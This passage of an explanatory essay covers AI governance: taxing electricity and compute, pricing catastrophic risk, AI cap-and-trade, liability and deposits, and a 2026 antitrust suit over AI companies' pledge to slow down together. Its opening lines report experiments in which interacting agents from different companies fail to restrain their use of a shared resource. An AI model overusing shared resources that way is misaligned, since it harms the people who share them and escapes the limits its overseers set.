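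Whoever runs a booking system or a shared computer can impose a rule like this, just as a village can set a catch limit for its lake. Paliskara and colleagues warn that nobody may be able to do so when agents from different companies start interacting on their own. The experiments are good evidence of how such failures can happen, but weak evidence of how often they will happen in real use, because the groups were small and the stakes were invented.

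### What a tax on AI would have to measure

Faivre and Cen give three reasons for taxing AI: to discourage harm, to compensate the people who bear the costs, and to pay for regulators. Electricity is the easiest thing to tax because utilities already meter it. A power company in Ohio told residents to expect bills $27 higher from June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Virginia has since approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. But even with a tax on electricity, it is hard to separate AI from other computing, and companies can move to places with lower taxes, as lead recyclers did when American rules tightened.

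Catastrophic risk is much harder to tax. Suppose a disaster would kill 100 million people, and the government values each life at $10 million, for a total loss of $1,000 trillion. If training a model adds a one in a million chance of that disaster, the right tax is $1 billion. At one in 10,000, the tax should be $100 billion, and at one in 100 million, it should be $10 million. Nobody can currently say which of these probabilities is closest, and Faivre and Cen call such estimates inherently speculative. A tax that doesn't match the harm exactly can still raise money for safety research or inspections.

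A government could tax or limit the amount of computing, since it can count chips and operations. But the tax or limit would treat an operation used to design a vaccine the same as one used to design a weapon. Similarly, a sulphur permit covered a ton of emissions whether it was released in a desert or upwind of a city.

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose tradable permits to encourage companies to use less computing, with the aim of cutting emissions and helping smaller companies compete. Such a scheme would have to count everyday use as well as training, because by their estimate, answering a year of ChatGPT prompts takes about as many operations as training a leading model.

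Permits meant to make AI safer would need a different design. Bornstein and Bedi give the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which developed much more efficient methods while American export rules restricted its access to chips. Greater efficiency is good for the climate, but it also makes powerful models cheaper to build. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a fixed limit would allow 32 times as much effective computing after five years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit or measure dangerous abilities directly.

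### Liability after the harm

Liability doesn't require anyone to predict the risk, because a court can wait until somebody has been harmed. The court then has to establish how large the loss was and which system caused it. This could work for an AI agent that deletes a company's records, but it would have done little about leaded petrol, because nobody could identify the individual victims.

Liability also works badly for very large disasters. A company worth $500 billion cannot pay for $1,000 trillion of harm, so the threat of a lawsuit makes it account for only a tiny part of the risk. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages in smaller cases that show a company was taking such a risk. This would deter companies before a disaster, but the court would again have to estimate how likely the disaster had been. Bornstein and Bedi suggest a deposit that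 a company gets back with interest if its model causes no safety problems for a set period. The deposit would secure some money in advance, but someone would still have to detect the problems and decide which ones count.

### An antitrust suit over slowing down

Competing companies might agree to develop AI more slowly, but American antitrust law could prevent it. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Less than a week later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that would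 make their subscriptions less valuable.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. But *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' own suit cites a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". A company that slows down alone is in much the same position as a fisher who leaves fish for a competitor. The law professor Jonathan Adler argued in 2004 that antitrust law had made it harder for American fishermen to protect fish stocks by agreeing to catch less.

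The plaintiffs have not proved that the companies made an agreement, and publicly supporting the same idea is not necessarily an agreement. If they did agree, safety may be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Suppose a slowdown costs subscribers $1 billion and spares everyone else $10 billion in expected harm. A court that considers only the effect on competition and customers would count only the $1 billion. The plaintiffs' suspicion is still reasonable, because companies could use safety as an excuse to compete less and charge more.

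Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the companies did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs accept that companies may ask for an exemption or for regulation. A legal requirement to slow down would not depend on a private agreement, but President Trump has rejected calls for regulation.
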